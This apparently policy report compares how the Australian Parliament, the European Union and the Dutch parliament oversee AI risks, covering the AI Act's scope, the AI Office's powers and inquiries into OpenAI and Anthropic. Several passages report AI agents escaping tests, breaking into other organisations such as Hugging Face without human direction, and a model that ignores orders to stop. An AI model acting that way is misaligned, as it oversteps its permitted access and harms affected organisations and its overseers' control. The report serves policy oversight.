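The committee's speed was its main strength. Because it already existed when the breach became public, it could hear from a senior OpenAI executive and send advice to the prime minister within three weeks. Members from both main parties agreed on the advice. In the United States, where several Democrats want a similar committee, Congress would have had to choose among at least eleven existing committees.

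Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions himself. Duniam had a point, since committees rely on outside experts for this kind of help. But a committee with specialist staff would not need a witness to volunteer questions, and a committee with only three months to work has little chance to recruit such staff.

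The committee's independence was also disputed. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government faced accusations of vetting the October letter and that one senator was worried about interference. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has to let the prime minister check its reports because they draw on secret material. A committee that works mainly from public evidence has no such reason to show ministers its advice in advance.

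The fullest account of the breach came from the government's correspondence, not the committee's hearings. Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, asked for the correspondence, and Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released it on 23 November. The committee had delivered its final report by the next day, so it had almost no time to use the documents or to call back OpenAI and Services Australia to explain the delays the documents revealed.

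A permanent committee could do that. In early 2025 the audit committee recommended one, a statutory joint committee on AI and emerging technologies, but Parliament created a temporary committee instead. A statute would protect a permanent committee better than another resolution would, because it would require each new Parliament to appoint members. It could also give the committee a right to confidential briefings on AI incidents, which would matter most in cases like this one, where the government knew about a break-in days before the public did.

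## The European Union: AI supervision that excludes national security

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand records from the companies that build general-purpose AI models, can test the models, and can order them off the European market. British ministers lack equivalent powers. But EU law leaves military and national security uses of AI to the 27 member states, and lawyers dispute whether that law covers the tests in which AI agents broke into other organisations in summer 2026. By 6 December the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened a formal investigation into either company.

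### Where the AI Act stops

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers both general-purpose models and the AI systems that companies and public bodies build on them. Article 2 excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public agencies or private contractors. *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article with the lawmakers' explanations, attributes the exclusion mainly to the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of member states.

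The word "exclusively" matters because a hospital and an army can use the same model. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model in Europe, and several organisations use systems built on it.

| Use | Does the act cover the system? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital sorts patient records | Yes | A national regulator, or the Commission if one company made both the model and the system |
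| A defence ministry analyses satellite images | No | The member state |
| The ministry lends its system to police looking for a missing person | Yes, for the police's use | A national regulator |
| A contractor sells a targeting system only to armed forces | No | The member state |

In all four cases, the company that built the model still seems to have a developer's duties to the Commission. The military exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the research exemptions in the same article mention both systems and models. A developer therefore could not escape supervision of a model on general sale by also selling it to an army.

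The Commission could learn from a company's records that a model tends to ignore orders to stop, but it could not make a defence ministry disclose where it had installed that model. The ministry answers to its national parliament, whose members have no right to see the company's records. Unless the Commission warned the government, neither the Commission nor the parliament would know that a dangerous model was running a sensitive system.

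The act excludes national security but covers public security, and the two are hard to separate, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site. A system that scans crowds for terrorists could plausibly fall under either. A government that wanted to avoid the act's rules would have reason to classify the system as national security, though a future court ruling could narrow the exclusion.

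### What the Commission can do

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, each stronger than the last.

The office can first require a company to hand over technical documents and other information. If that isn't enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must give the evaluators access to the model, including its source code if the office requests it. Finally, the office can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

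The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's owner, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can also make that promise binding and close the case. This could improve safety faster than a legal fight, but legislators would need to see the terms to judge whether the company had promised enough.

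Developers of the most advanced models must address several kinds of large-scale risk, including loss of control, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). EU officials can therefore ask a company how it would prevent a loss of control without first estimating how likely one is. Estimating that probability has been an obstacle to listing the danger in the British register.

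A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can trigger an evaluation by issuing an alert. The European Commission convened the panel for a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-wrote the 2026 comparison of 24 countries' AI institutions, and its members include Charlotte Stix, who led the work on the loss-of-control taxonomy. Members have signed confidentiality declarations, so they may not be free to tell legislators what they learn.

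### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's break-ins became public just before these powers took effect. An association of small technology companies complained that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. But by 1 August the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported.

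The companies supplied some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

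A request for information comes before formal proceedings, though some reports in October described this one as an investigation. In December a Commission spokesperson said officials were "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisations.

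The companies' best legal defence may be a research exemption. The act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the exemption just as broadly. Lawmakers said they wanted to support innovation and protect scientific freedom.

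The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could arguably include an agent inside another company's servers. But the phrase suggests a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these companies had not meant their agents to leave the test.

The exemption also ends once a model goes on sale. If European customers could already use the model being tested, the company would find it harder to rely on the exemption. The Commission can partly settle this by asking which versions were involved and when each went on the market.

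A third argument is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as people familiar with the case told Bloomberg. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This is probably the Commission's strongest argument, because a duty to assess the risks of development would achieve little if it began only at release. The duty would still be hard to apply to a model that the company had never sold in Europe.

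The outcome matters to planners because it affects more than these two companies. If the exemption covers such tests, EU rules have much the same gap in oversight of models used inside companies that the British business committee found in UK rules.

Even if the Commission opens proceedings, a fine may not follow for a long time. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's enforcement of its law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main rules taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

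### What the European Parliament can do

The European Parliament's main role is to check whether the Commission is using its powers properly. Parliament cannot open or close cases against AI companies, and the act gives its members no right to read the companies' replies.

Parliament's committees can hold hearings and question commissioners, who normally attend. They can invite companies but cannot force them to come. Parliament can put some pressure on companies, however. In 2024 it withdrew access passes from Amazon's lobbyists after the company failed to attend hearings on working conditions. The committees on the internal market and civil liberties have a joint working group that follows how the Commission and member states implement the AI Act. Its members can keep returning to a subject after a hearing ends, but they cannot give the AI Office orders.

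Written questions have already produced useful facts. After the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model became known, Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. She also said that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and access to models (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

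Müller's question gave other members a staffing figure they could use, though it did not change any rule. Christoph cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the safety unit does most of that work, its staff of 40 would need to grow about fourfold. Parliament shares control of the EU budget with the member states' governments, so members can press for those posts during budget negotiations. They could also ask how many of the 40 are working on OpenAI and Anthropic, and the answer would not reveal anything about the companies.

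Parliament can veto some changes to the act's technical rules. The act lets the Commission change certain details by itself, such as the computing power above which officials presume that a model poses a large-scale risk. Members normally have three months to object. Parliament could use the veto to stop the Commission from weakening a threshold, but not to impose a stricter one. The Commission's authority runs until 1 August 2029 and renews unless Parliament or the governments oppose the renewal.

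The act also requires the Commission to give Parliament a general review by 2 August 2029 and an assessment of enforcement by 2 August 2031, five years after the AI Office gained its powers. Both will come too late to help members oversee the current inquiries. A yearly confidential briefing on incidents would be more useful, and members could ask for one without changing the law.

Parliament's most powerful option is to amend the AI Act, but this requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of member governments. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July, after the Commission proposed simplifying it and delaying some rules for high-risk systems. The Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act for Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir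 in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Parliament can ask the Commission to propose liability rules again, but it cannot introduce the bill itself.

### Risk assessment for the whole Union

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published the Preparedness Union Strategy in March 2025. It covers emergencies of all kinds, from floods to armed attack, and its best-known advice is for households to keep 72 hours of supplies. It also promised a comprehensive assessment of the risks and threats facing the whole EU by the end of 2026.

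The Commission does not appear to have published that assessment by early December. Members of the European Parliament therefore cannot tell whether it will list AI as a separate danger, treat it as something that worsens other dangers, or leave out loss of control. Its coverage will also depend on what governments share, because the EU treaties let each government withhold information it considers essential to its security.

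The Commission deals with the misuse of AI largely through cybersecurity. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen warned that advanced AI can find ways to exploit software in minutes or hours. A major flaw can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, but an attacker with AI would need only computing power to find one.

The AI Office is mainly responsible for overseeing the risk of losing control of AI, and it checks how companies assess that risk. But each company assesses its own model. A health minister would not learn from that assessment how many European hospitals depend on the model or whether they could work without it. The Union-wide assessment is the obvious place to cover this, and members could ask the Commission to include it before the document is final.

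### The Dutch assessment and its parliament

The Netherlands bases its national security strategy for 2023 to 2029 on a government-wide risk analysis. The Dutch government (2026) confirmed in June that the strategy and the analysis remained its framework. Because the analysis came before the strategy, it predates the evidence from recent AI agents.

Dutch legislators were early to raise the risk of losing control of AI. In May 2024, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* (Six Dijkstra, 2024) asked the government to map the effects of AI developments, partly because people might lose control of advanced autonomous systems. The motion also cited automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance and disinformation.

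Seven months later the government sent parliament a public analysis of AI and national security, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024), by the civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV). It covers six national interests: territorial, physical, economic and ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. The agencies concluded that AI would very probably strengthen existing threats. Hackers, spies, terrorists and criminals could do more with less skill, time and money. The country could also come to depend on large technology companies and foreign suppliers.

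They thought the threat to national security comes from how people use AI and with what intent, not from the technology itself. Although they dismissed the idea that AI would end humanity, they described people's inability to understand how large models reach decisions as a serious and possibly dangerous weakness. But none of the headings in their chapter on threats concerns a system that escapes its operators' control.

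The 2026 incidents fit this approach poorly because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a hostile person directing them. The Dutch agencies could include such cases without a new method by starting with the harm to each of the six interests, whether or not anyone intended it.

Parliament received the analysis with a one-page letter, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, in which Van Weel (2024) promised that the government would consider the findings in any change of course for the security strategy. He did not name a minister responsible for AI risks, propose a specific action or set a date. Legislators got a clear account of how the agencies saw AI, but little they could use to check whether anyone had acted on it.

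The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that the government had no overall view of the strategy's progress, because each ministry mostly monitored its own part. In June 2026, *Motie van het lid Mathlouti* (Mathlouti, 2026) proposed that the government create a single monitoring system and keep parliament informed. Dutch motions put a specific request on record but do not legally bind the government.

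Members have used written questions for more urgent AI risks. On 24 April 2026, two of them asked about reports that unauthorised people might have gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Ministers Van Weel and Aerts (2026) replied 38 days later, on 1 June. That may be quick enough for a policy question, but it would be far too slow if attackers were already using the model.

The Dutch parliament also has to oversee the uses of AI that the EU's AI Act excludes. The intelligence services' analysis is mainly about how others might use AI, so members of parliament need to ask separately which systems the services and the armed forces run, and whether staff can switch them off.
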